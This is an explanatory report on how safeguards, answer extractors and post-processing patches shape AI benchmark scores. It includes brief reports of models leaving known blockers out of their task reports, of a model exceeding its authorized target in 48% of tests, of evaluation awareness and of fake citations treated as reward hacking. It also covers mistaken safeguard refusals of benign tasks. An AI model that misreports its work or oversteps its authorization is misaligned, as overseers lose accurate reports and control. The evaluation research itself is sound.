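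Phrase matching can miss a refusal that uses none of the listed phrases, and it can count a full answer as a refusal because the answer opens with an apology. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and 60 of the refusals contain a listed phrase. After further training it still refuses 90, but 88 of the refusals contain a listed phrase. Its score rises from 60% to 88%, although judging the same responses by content would give 90% both times.

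A content judge still has to decide what counts as a refusal. If a response declines the specific request but gives general background, two careful readers could classify it differently. The result therefore depends partly on the judge's instructions, and switching judges between two versions of a model can create a trend even if both versions behave the same way.

In safety tests, broken outputs can raise a score instead of lowering it. An empty or garbled response to a harmful request contains nothing harmful, so a judge that checks only for harm will count it as safe. The error messages that gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3% on SecEval would have scored close to perfect on such a test. An evaluator can catch this by sending harmless requests through the same software, since a broken model will fail those too.

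In a product, a refusal may come from a protection outside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, the safety report published with that model, separates model-level protections, such as safety training, from product-level ones, such as running the coding agent in a sealed environment with limited network access. A published rate is much easier to interpret when the developer says which level it covers. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy even without the protections that operate outside the model. This estimate therefore describes the model itself, and it amounts to about one violation in 2,100 outputs. It assumes conversations like those people had with an earlier model, so it does not apply to a test made up of harmful requests.

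OpenAI's announcement of a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, is less clear about whether safeguards were on during testing. It reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. The announcement states that condition only for the older model. The drop is due to the change of model if OpenAI also tested Astra without safeguards, but the safeguards could account for some of it if they were left on.

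### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos come close to a natural experiment on this question. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mythos also has safeguards, which Mowshowitz notes are more permissive, so even a Mythos score may not reflect the underlying model alone.

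According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send cybersecurity queries flagged by Fable's safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5. A Fable score can therefore include answers from a weaker model. This rerouting changes the outputs, so the model is unchanged only in the sense that its weights stay the same.

The table compares the two configurations over three generations. The version 5 figures come from a compilation by the trade publication R&D World (2026), the 5.1 figures from the software company Vellum, which cites Anthropic's announcement, and the 5.2 figures from the product page.

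| Version and test | Mythos (%) | Fable (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 0.5 |
| 5, SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 0.3 |
| 5, OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 |
| 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 5.1 |
| 5.2, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 0.7 |

The safeguards made almost no difference to ordinary software engineering or computer use. The gaps are larger on Terminal-Bench, where a model works through a command line. According to Digital Applied (2026), an analysis of the June system card, 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials triggered a safety refusal and fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. If the safeguards did not affect the other trials, the trials that fell back succeeded about 18 percentage points less often than they would have with Mythos (3.7 ÷ 0.209).

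A few points can matter a good deal in a comparison. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7% on that test, so Mythos 5 led it by 5.3 points, while Fable 5 led it by only 1.6. The two scores therefore give very different estimates of how much the new model had improved. Someone choosing a product for command-line work would want Fable 5's score.

The 5.1 gap is harder to interpret. According to Vellum, it came from tasks where "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" stepped in. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, describes those tasks as having no cybersecurity content. On these accounts, the safeguards stepped in by mistake and lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points. But if Anthropic had already replaced them by the time of the release, 55.8% may have been too low even as a score for the released product. The 0.7-point gap for 5.2 doesn't show that the safeguards have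 improved since, because it comes from a different test and could easily be noise.

Anthropic labels safeguards fairly carefully in its table for version 5.2. According to a note, the scores for its own models were measured with safeguards on unless otherwise marked. Three rows in the Fable column are marked as Mythos scores, including 89.6% for rediscovering known software vulnerabilities and 85.1% for designing proteins that bind to a target. These scores reflect the model with looser safeguards. Ordinary Fable customers should not expect the same results, because Fable blocks or limits work in these areas.

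Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figure labels in three sections from "Mythos" to "Fable". Outside testers had a harder time because they could not turn the safeguards off. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, which refused some prompts and passed others to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so the result could hardly count as a score for Fable 5. When Fable 5 returned in July after an export ban, many users thought it had become worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group found within a day that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

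The Mythos score is more useful for assessing dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological research that might be misused, because that assessment depends on what a model can do if the safeguards fail. In the exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of the 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria judged that they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. The teams also had serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to the product's interface and tools, so even this test did not measure the model alone.

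A test of Mythos can miss weaknesses in Fable, though, because Fable's safeguards pass some users' queries to a fallback model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests for version 5.1 took place on that model.

Some alignment scores for Mythos also depend on a cut-off chosen after the model has finished. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an audit in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge rated each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. Anthropic reports the share rated 6 or higher, which was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Ratings from 2 to 5 cover weak evidence, or awareness with no link to anything the model did. Counting those transcripts would raise both shares without changing the transcripts themselves. The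 comparison between the two models is more informative than either percentage, provided the judge and its instructions stayed the same. cheema mainly objects that even a precise share would not show how much the awareness changed the model's behavior.

### Instructions that reduce omissions

Safeguards can replace a model's output with another model's, and a product can change what the model itself writes by adding to the prompt. OpenAI's alignment tests for GPT-6.2 include a case of the second kind. The two new models, Astra and Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the tests, but *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing the system card, notes that they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, a model might find that a file it needs is missing and then describe the task as done without mentioning the file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2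 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior under "Blocker Deception".

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This improvement comes from re-generation. Re-scoring the old reports could not reproduce it, because they never contained the missing information.

Codex users benefit from the instructions because they are more likely to learn that something blocked the work. The higher omission rate without the instructions still describes the model. A company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 is safer assuming that higher rate unless it adds similar instructions and tests them.

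Comparing GPT-6.2 with its predecessor would take four measurements, covering each model with and without the instructions. If an evaluator tested the new model only with the instructions and the old one only without them, the product could appear more honest than before even though the model had become less honest. The instructions might help GPT-6 Astra just as much.

How specific the instructions are also matters. A general request to report anything that prevented the work could help with obstacles nobody anticipated. An instruction to mention missing files would mostly help on tests that involve missing files, and a good score on those tests would be weak evidence about other kinds of omission. An evaluator could check whether the instructions help more broadly by testing them on obstacles they do not mention, such as a failed network connection or a password that no longer works.

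## Evidence from deployed products and the case for scoring whole systems

As OpenAI could with Codex, companies that sell cited answers can either wait for a model that makes fewer mistakes or add something around the current one. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) did the latter with a retrieval product they were developing at Amazon. Their work is unusually useful here because people who knew the subject judged the results, rather than an automatic scorer.

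### How CiteFix corrects a product's citations

The product tells its model to end each factual statement with a citation. CiteFix splits the answer after each citation and treats each piece as one factual point. If a point has two citations, CiteFix compares the point with every retrieved document and cites the two that match best. It can do this while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen, and it never changes the answer's wording.

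The team's audit suggested that correcting citations would fix most of the problem. One of the models, Model C, often stated facts that the cited documents did not support. About 80% of those facts appeared in another retrieved document, and the rest appeared in none. After correction, only a third of the remaining unsupported facts had the wrong citation, and two-thirds were invented. The paper gives no counts, but its percentages would fit 25 wrong citations and 6 invented facts before correction, and 3 and 6 afterward. The invented facts still have citations after correction because CiteFix never changes the number of citations.

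Maheshwari and colleagues describe the right document to cite as the one the model generated the fact from. The auditors checked only whether a document contained the fact, so these results measure support, not citation faithfulness.

The table compares the matching methods on Model C's answers. The gains are relative to Model C without correction, and nine out of ten facts took no longer than the time shown.

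| How the software picks a document | Question-level accuracy | Facts correctly cited | Seconds per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared keywords | +12.7% | +12.0% | 0.014 |
| Shared keywords, plus some weight for relevance to the question | +15.5% | +13.6% | 0.015 |
| Similarity of meaning, standard model | +2.6% | +3.2% | 0.389 |
| Similarity of meaning, model trained on the product's own material | +15.8% | +13.7% | 0.389 |
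| Model C chooses the document | +1.9% | +7.0% | 1.586 |

Counting shared words worked far better than asking a language model and took about a hundredth of the time. The language model had to reply with only a document number, without any reasoning, so a stronger model or a longer prompt might do better.

Model A costs 12 times as much as Model C and is about three times slower. Without correction, it was only 7.9% more accurate than uncorrected Model C, so Model C with correction beat it. But correction also improved Model A, to 21% above uncorrected Model C. Model B, a newer model at about three times Model C's price, reached the same 21% without correction.

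### Turning citation changes into whole questions

The accuracy measure in these experiments counts an answer as correct only if it scores at least 0.8 on each of five components and contains no more than one invented fact. Three components measure the relevance of the cited pages, the keywords and the facts. The other two measure completeness and the share of facts that the citations support.

A threshold like this can turn a small change in supported facts into a large change in accuracy. Suppose a system answers 50 questions with ten facts each. In 38 answers the citations support nine facts, and in the other 12 they support only seven, so those 12 fail. If the software corrects one citation in each of six failing answers, the number of supported facts rises from 426 to 432, an increase of 1.4%. Accuracy rises from 38 of the 50 questions to 44, an increase of 15.8%.

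An answer can also improve from four supported facts out of ten to seven without raising accuracy, because it is still below the 0.8 threshold. This may be why the language-model matcher improved the share of correctly cited facts by 7.0% but accuracy by only 1.9%. With keyword and relevance matching, the two gains were close (13.6% and 15.5%), so the threshold alone does not explain the main result.

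The test used only 50 questions, and two auditors needed two and a half days for each row of the comparison. Most of the published gains are multiples of 1/38, or 2.6%, which suggests that uncorrected Model C passed 38 questions and each additional pass counted as a 2.6% gain. If so, Model C passed 44 with its best correction and uncorrected Model A passed 41, a difference that could easily be luck. This reconstruction is uncertain because some figures, including the 15.5%, do not fit it exactly.

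Maheshwari and colleagues also picked the best methods on the same 50 questions they used to report the gains, which tends to overstate those gains. They published only relative figures, for three anonymous models and Qwen 2.5 14B. A relative gain of 15% could mean a rise from 20% to 23% or from 80% to 92%, and those would be very different products to a customer. There is good evidence that citation correction helped this product with Model C, but only weak evidence of how much.

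### Audits of search and research products

Outside researchers have checked citations in commercial products since at least 2023, when Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang published *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), the 2023 audit found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. Maheshwari and colleagues cite a citation accuracy of about 74% from the same audit. The figures are compatible because the first is a share of sentences, including those with no citation, and the second is a share of citations.

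*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions that required searching the web. For each citation, software checked whether the link opened. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows five of the models, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones.

| Model | Link opens (%) | Page on topic (%) | Page supports claim (%) |
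|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages will probably trust the report too much. The first column is also the easiest to improve afterward, because a program can delete dead links without reading anything.

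When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues plausibly attribute this to information overload, but their own software may contribute. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, their parser applies it to every uncited sentence before it. If the citation was intended for only the last of three sentences, the audit may wrongly count the other two as failures. Longer searches could produce more passages of that kind.

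This audit also ran every model inside the researchers' own agent, with their own prompt, so ChatGPT or Gemini as sold could do better or worse. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects results for the products themselves from two other benchmarks. On one, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On the other, which uses 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system reached 65% for citation quality. These results are too far apart for me to call the products reliable or unreliable.

 

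Automated checkers cannot always verify a citation. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a judge model re-examined 6,852 citations that an earlier check had classed as real, and its results were inconclusive for 2.74% of them. In nearly a quarter of those cases, its explanation mentioned a page that refused access or would not load. The study reports the inconclusive citations separately, whereas Onweller and colleagues count a blocked page as a failed link. A paywall therefore lowers a product's score only in Onweller and colleagues' audit, even though a subscriber could open the page.

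A bigger problem is that checkers disagree about whether a citation supports its sentence. Goo gave the same 300 cited sentences to three checkers, and when one flagged citations as unsupported, another accepted between 60% and 80% of them. Strict checkers also recognized only a quarter of the supported claims in a labelled test set. An audit that uses a single checker can still compare products, provided the checker doesn't misread one product's style more often than another's.

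### What outsiders can work out

People outside the company see only the finished answer. They can check whether its citations support its claims, but they can't tell whether the model or a later step attached the citations, or how many claims a filter deleted before the answer was shown. So two products with the same score could need different repairs.

Researchers with access to a system's intermediate steps can measure the errors at each step, which nobody can do from outside a closed product. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines three open-source research systems in which several agents pass work to one another. It calculates each agent's error rate from a sample of sentences in that agent's output.

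Outsiders can study deployed products to some extent. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models searched for, found and cited when asked about US Senate races. *CITECHOICE* (2026) uses a stand-in, a model prompted to act as the answering component of a commercial search product, and tests how the presentation of documents affects which ones it cites. The researchers control everything in the experiment, but a real product may have steps that the stand-in lacks.

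Another approach is to ask the same questions through a company's developer interface and through its public website. If the answers differ, the cause is probably something in the product, such as its instructions, search settings or safeguards. A 2026 dispute over election answers depended on this comparison.

### Chatbot answers about voting

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report a test of seven AI platforms before the US midterms. The nonprofit's researchers took common voter questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate was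 one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

NPR covered the test in November 2026, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit that ran the test said it had obtained comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection matters if the missing parts would have changed the answers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes several of them. Claude.ai, the public website, adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation and shows people with voting questions a banner that directs them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. The banner helps a voter who follows it, but it doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the model's answer. Web search could matter more, because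 a model's training ends before many election rules are final. With search enabled, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 used it for 92% and 95% of Anthropic's test questions about the midterms.

The nonprofit's reply is strong if it put the same questions to both interfaces at about the same time. Comparable error rates would then mean that the website's additions did little to prevent these mistakes, and that ordinary users saw them too. If the web check was small or came weeks later, Anthropic's objection would be more convincing. Either way, the developer-interface result is relevant to anyone who uses a voting guide that another company built on Claude.

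In 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models' answers to common election questions. The organizers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that they had connected to the models through developer interfaces. These do not always give the same answers as the chatbots, but the chatbots and other services rely on them. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that the experts judged about half of the answers inaccurate.

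Other 2026 tests gave error rates that look inconsistent, partly because they count different things. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers to its general English questions were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Leaving out the incomplete and unclear answers lowers that to about 12%, close to the nonprofit's 13.9%. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI test that found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers, but that test used different questions and only four chatbots.

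In the nonprofit's test, 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error message or nothing, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An error rate that covers only the answers given would exclude these cases, even though the product has also failed a Spanish speaker who gets no answer.

### The case for scoring the system

A voter who asks about a deadline receives the model's text along with whatever the search found and any banner, and whether that voter turns up on the right day depends on all of these. Likewise, a customer who clicks on a citation in Amazon's product wants a page that supports the sentence, and has no reason to care whether the model or a keyword rule chose it. On this view, a fix that takes 0.015 seconds and saves the cost of a larger model is progress, and a score that leaves it out understates how good the product has become.

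Fixes outside the model also have practical advantages. A developer can read a keyword rule, test it on stored answers and switch it off if it causes problems. Retraining is slower and can damage other abilities, which is one reason Maheshwari and colleagues give for preferring retrieval. Scoring the whole system also reveals faults that testing the model alone would miss, such as a search tool that returns last year's voting rules.

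A model's weights can't produce answers without a prompt, a length limit and software to run them, so every "model" score is the score of a whole system. Since evaluators have to choose some system, they may as well choose the one people use.

### The case for scoring the model

Model-level scores are still useful, even though that last argument is right about the facts. Evaluators can run every model in the same simple system and attribute most of the difference between scores to the models. That system is artificial and may suit some models better than others, but comparing each model inside a different product would be worse.

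Model-level scores are also needed because a patch may not carry over to a new model or task. In CiteFix, keyword and relevance matching improved Model C by 15.5%, but on the same 50 questions it cut Model B's lead over the baseline from 21% to 10.5%, apparently because it replaced good citations with worse ones. A company that upgraded from the patched Model C to Model B and kept the patch would pay more for a less accurate product than the old one. CiteFix also needs retrieved documents to choose from, so it can't help with tasks where the model writes from memory.

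For alignment, the main worry is about dispositions, the tendencies a model carries from one task to another. Suppose a model tends to attach a plausible source without checking it. In a search product, citation correction would hide most of the damage. The same tendency could reappear when the model reports which tests it ran on a program, where no software corrects its claims. The product's citation score alone would not have revealed this risk.

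A poor model-level citation score is only weak evidence that a model tends to misreport its work. The model may just be bad at matching citation numbers to documents, as many of the small models in earlier experiments were. Distinguishing the two explanations would require testing the model on other tasks where it could misreport its work.

### Which decisions need which score

Most of the disagreement goes away once someone has to make a particular decision.

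| Decision | What to score |
|---|---|
| Choosing a product to use | The product as sold, on the buyer's own kind of question |
| Choosing a model to build on | Each candidate inside the planned system, with and without its patches |
| Judging whether a training method worked | The model before and after, in one common system |
| Keeping a patch after an upgrade | The new model with and without the patch |
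| Judging what could happen if safeguards fail | The model without safeguards |
| Judging the risk from ordinary public access | The product with safeguards on, including attempts to get around them |

The last two rows often apply to the same release decision. Before launching Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run a political influence campaign without human direction. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 each completed more than half of the tasks. The result with safeguards better indicates what a customer could get the product to do, while the result without them better indicates how much depends on the safeguards working.

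## What evaluation reports disclose and which checks expose pipeline gains

Readers can choose the right score for a decision only if the report explains what the score includes, and many reports don't. In the cybersecurity audit, 44 of 72 pipeline settings could not be reproduced from the benchmarks' documentation. Lyu found 17 sets of results in 18 releases of reasoning models. For three of those sets, neither the paper nor the code made clear how the developers had read the answers.

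### Surveys of reporting practice

Researchers who study cited text also rarely measure the same thing. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* covers 134 papers on generating text with links to evidence, which used 300 different metrics, 231 datasets and 19 evaluation frameworks. Only two of the frameworks, ALCE and G-Eval (in which a language model rates the text), appeared in more than one paper. When two papers use different metrics on different data, a reader cannot tell whether the higher score comes from a better model, a later repair step or an easier metric. Human ratings were hard to compare too, because many studies invented their own criteria.

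Of the 126 works that drew on outside sources, about 18% added the sources after generating the text. For these methods, the survey recommends also measuring preservation, which is how much of the original text survives. That would expose a system that improved its citations by rewriting the answer, but measuring how much the post-generation step contributed also requires the score from before that step. The survey's literature search took place in February 2025, so reporting may have improved since.

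In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) checked how typical published scores are for embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can find other texts with a similar meaning. Many of these models also take a short instruction describing the task. The main benchmark, MTEB, uses one instruction per model and task, which developers can supply themselves. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen generated about 40 plausible instructions for each of 11 tasks and ran six models with all of them.

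For most of the models, published scores tended to be above the median for these instructions. Some were well below it, particularly for the BGE family, so the default instruction can also make a model look worse than it is. When bge-large used its best instruction on each task and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Any of the six models could come first if someone chose the best instructions for it and the worst for the rest.

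Choosing an instruction isn't strictly post-processing, because a new instruction changes the outputs. But a developer can choose an extractor or a citation threshold in the same way, and it need not be deliberate. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that someone may simply report whichever setting worked best during development. Their study covered only English tests and models with at most 0.6 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens with large commercial models.

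### Six checks and what they cost

An evaluator with access to the pipeline can find most of these effects with a few checks. The first is to store the raw outputs, because several of the others reuse them.

| Check | What it isolates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Store the raw outputs | Nothing alone, but re-scoring is impossible without them | Disk space |
| Re-score with a second extractor | Answers that the first extractor missed or misread | Little computing, a few hours of human reading |
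| Give the baseline the same steps | Gains from comparing a patched model with an unpatched one | Re-scoring, or a new run if nobody kept the old outputs |
| Remove each step in turn | What each step adds to the finished system | One re-scoring per step, or a new run if the step affects the prompt |
| Apply the steps to a random or trivial model | Points that need no ability | Very little |
| Test on data kept out of tuning | Rules that fit only the questions used to write them | Fewer questions for the final score |

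**Raw outputs.** The harness must save each response before any step alters it. A file of extracted answers can't replace the raw responses, because it omits the text that the extractor skipped. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends keeping the full logs of both the model and any judge model, and recording the model version, the company serving the model, the code version and the scoring settings. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since 100,000 responses of 1,000 words each take up about 600 megabytes.

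**A second extractor** is most informative when its weaknesses differ from the first one's, such as a language model used alongside a strict pattern rule. People can then read a sample of the responses where the two disagree, and a smaller sample where they agree, in case both make the same mistake. In a handbook on training models with reinforcement learning, Verma lists the extractor, the sample size and the text-generation settings as the first three things to check when an evaluation result changes and nobody can reproduce it.

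The evaluator should also publish the number of missing or unreadable answers, because it limits how far the score could be wrong:

lowest possible score = right answers ÷ all questions

highest possible score = (right answers + missing answers) ÷ all questions

The research group Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with the test environments. Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477, or 70.0%. Its score on all 500 would be between 66.8% and 71.4%. That range is narrow enough for most purposes, but too wide to rank two models whose scores are one point apart.

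Evaluators can reasonably treat missing answers in different ways, so readers need to know which policy produced a score. When Epoch AI compared companies that serve the same open model, it retried failed requests up to three times and counted any that still failed as wrong, because the reliability of the service was part of what it wanted to measure. For its public benchmark results, it normally makes sure no errors remain before it reports a score.

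**A random or trivial model** shows how many points the pipeline awards regardless of ability. The right choice depends on the metric. It could be a program that always answers "A" on a multiple-choice test, or one that copies the top passage on a citation test, as in ALCE's comparison. Its output should go through every step that the real model's output does. If random answers to four-option questions score well above 25%, something in the pipeline is supplying answers.

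Someone who adds phrases to an extractor until it parses every response in a test has fitted the extractor to that test. The International Network suggests using two to five questions for exploration, then using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% out of tuning for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb because the number of questions matters more than the share.

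Reserving some questions for developing the answer extractor makes scores on small tests less precise. The GPQA-Diamond science test has only 198 questions. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is about 3 points when all the questions are scored and 6 points when only a quarter are. Developing the extractor on a different benchmark with the same answer format avoids most of this loss of precision.

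Evaluators also need to know how much a score varies between identical runs. Epoch AI ran an open OpenAI model on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and sampling temperatures, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much, so a six-point gain from a new prompt on this test could be luck. Re-scoring stored outputs with a fixed program avoids this variation, but with so few questions, the program's measured effect may still not match its effect on other questions.

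### Dividing a gain between a model and a patch

Suppose a company switches to a new model and adds a patch that corrects citations. It tests the old and new models, each with and without the patch, on the same 100 questions and counts the answers with correct citations.

| | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 70 |
| New model | 65 | 75 |

The company could truthfully announce a rise from 50 to 75. To find how much of that 25-point gain came from the new model, it might undo the changes one at a time. If it removes the patch first, the score falls 10 points, to 65, and restoring the old model lowers it another 15. If it restores the old model first, the score falls 5 points, to 70, and removing the patch lowers it another 20. The new model accounts for 60% of the gain in the first order and 20% in the second.

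The two orders disagree because the model and the patch fix some of the same answers. The new model alone fixes 15 of the old system's failures and the patch alone fixes 20, but 10 failures are on both lists. This overlap is called an interaction:

interaction = (new with patch − new without patch) − (old with patch − old without patch) = 10 − 20 = −10

A common kind of ablation removes one component at a time from the finished system, restoring each before removing the next. Here that would attribute 10 points to the patch and 5 to the model, leaving 10 of the 25 points unaccounted for. The separate losses can also add up to more than the total gain. This could happen if a quotation-repair step works only when the model has named the right document, because the step might then add nothing to an old model and a great deal to a new one.

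One convention, the Shapley value, averages over all the orders, crediting the model with 10 points and the patch with 15. These sum to the total gain, but neither matches a choice the company has to make. If the company will keep the patch in any case, upgrading the model adds 5 points. A customer who plans to use the model without the patch can expect the upgrade to add 15. Publishing all four scores lets readers calculate the difference relevant to them.

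CiteFix reports a much larger interaction between model and patch in a real case. Switching from Model C to Model B raised accuracy by 21% without the patch but lowered it by 5% with the patch, with both changes expressed as percentages of uncorrected Model C's accuracy. Whether a model change raises or lowers the score can therefore depend on the software around the model.

Filling in the four cells often takes little work. If the patch works only on finished text, the evaluator needs just one set of outputs from each model and can score each set with and without the patch. If the patch changes the prompt, all four cells need new outputs. The work of testing every combination of steps grows quickly, because *n* steps have 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten steps. An evaluator could instead remove the steps one at a time and then test the few pairs that seem likely to fix the same errors.

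Results for each question also make the comparison much more precise. If the company had tested each combination on a different set of 100 questions, the standard error of the interaction would be about 9 points, so a result of −10 could easily be chance. But the company used the same questions for all four combinations, and the interaction comes from exactly 10 of them. Comparing results question by question, which is impossible with only the four published averages, cuts the standard error to 3 points.

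Cruz and Hardt's unprocessing method in fairness research also puts both models through the same later step before comparing them. Two other fields faced similar scoring steps before language-model benchmarks became common, and one has handled them better than the other.

### BLEU scores in machine translation

For many years, researchers compared translation systems by their BLEU scores. BLEU measures how many short word sequences in a translation also appear in a human reference translation:

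BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. The brevity penalty lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference. Papers usually report the result multiplied by 100.

Software has to split both texts into units before counting matches, and there are several reasonable ways to do this. If the reference is "a well-known actor." and the system writes "a well-known actress.", splitting only at spaces gives three units, of which two match, so p₁ is 67%. Treating the hyphen and the full stop as separate units gives six, of which five match, so p₁ rises to 83% even though the translation hasn't changed.

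In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Matt Post (2018) showed that BLEU scores for the same system's output could differ by up to 1.8 points between common configurations. Many papers of the time claimed smaller improvements than that. The largest problem was that research groups each processed the reference translations in their own way and often did not describe how.

Post released a shared scorer called SacreBLEU. It downloads the standard test sets, takes ordinary text as input and splits it into tokens itself, following the scheme of the field's main annual competition. It also prints a short signature listing the settings and software version, which researchers can paste into a paper. This made full disclosure easier than partial disclosure, and SacreBLEU became a standard tool in the field.

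Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) reviewed 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that nearly all still relied on BLEU. Many still compared their systems with scores copied from earlier papers, sometimes without checking that the data and scoring matched. A shared scorer also can't fix BLEU's flaws. BLEU gives little credit to a good translation that uses different words from the reference, and a team can still gain points by changing its system's quotation marks to match the reference's style.

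### Point adjustment in anomaly detection

Anomaly detectors look for faults in streams of measurements, such as pressure readings from a water plant, by marking each moment as normal or abnormal. Evaluators usually report an F1 score, and many used to apply point adjustment before computing it. Point adjustment counts every moment of a fault as detected if the detector marks at least one of them as abnormal.

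The step is sensible in one respect, because an operator who receives one alarm during a five-minute fault can respond to it and does not need an alarm every second. But a single correct alarm can earn credit for hundreds of moments, while a false alarm counts as only one.

A detector that marks moments at random does very well under this rule. If it marks each moment with probability *p*, its chance of catching a fault that lasts *n* moments is:

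Pr(at least one alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and faults of 300 moments, that chance is 95%. If faults make up a tenth of the data, the random detector has a precision of 10%, a recall of 1% and an F1 score of about 0.02 before adjustment. Adjustment raises its recall to about 95%, its precision to about 91% and its F1 score to 0.93.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) ran this test on the field's usual datasets in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. With point adjustment, random scores did about as well as published methods, and sometimes better. Without it, published methods often did no better than an untrained network. The field had therefore reported years of progress using a metric that could not distinguish its methods from chance.

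They proposed giving credit for a whole fault only if the detector marks more than a chosen percentage of its moments. At 20%, the random detector in the example above would almost never get credit, because it marks about 1% of each fault. Another remedy is to count faults and false alarms in the same unit, which would keep the original idea that one alarm is enough to detect a fault.

Researchers did not settle on one replacement for point adjustment. Some kept using it, partly to compare their results with older ones, while others adopted new metrics. *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) tested 40 detection methods with a different main metric and found that simple statistical methods often did better than complicated neural networks. Translation probably changed faster because its annual competition already had an accepted scoring scheme that Post could build on.

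### What current reporting schemes cover

Language-model evaluation has no universally used equivalent of SacreBLEU, but several organizations have proposed rules for reporting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes it as voluntary guidance mainly for technical staff who evaluate models and agents. The International Network's guide followed in July.

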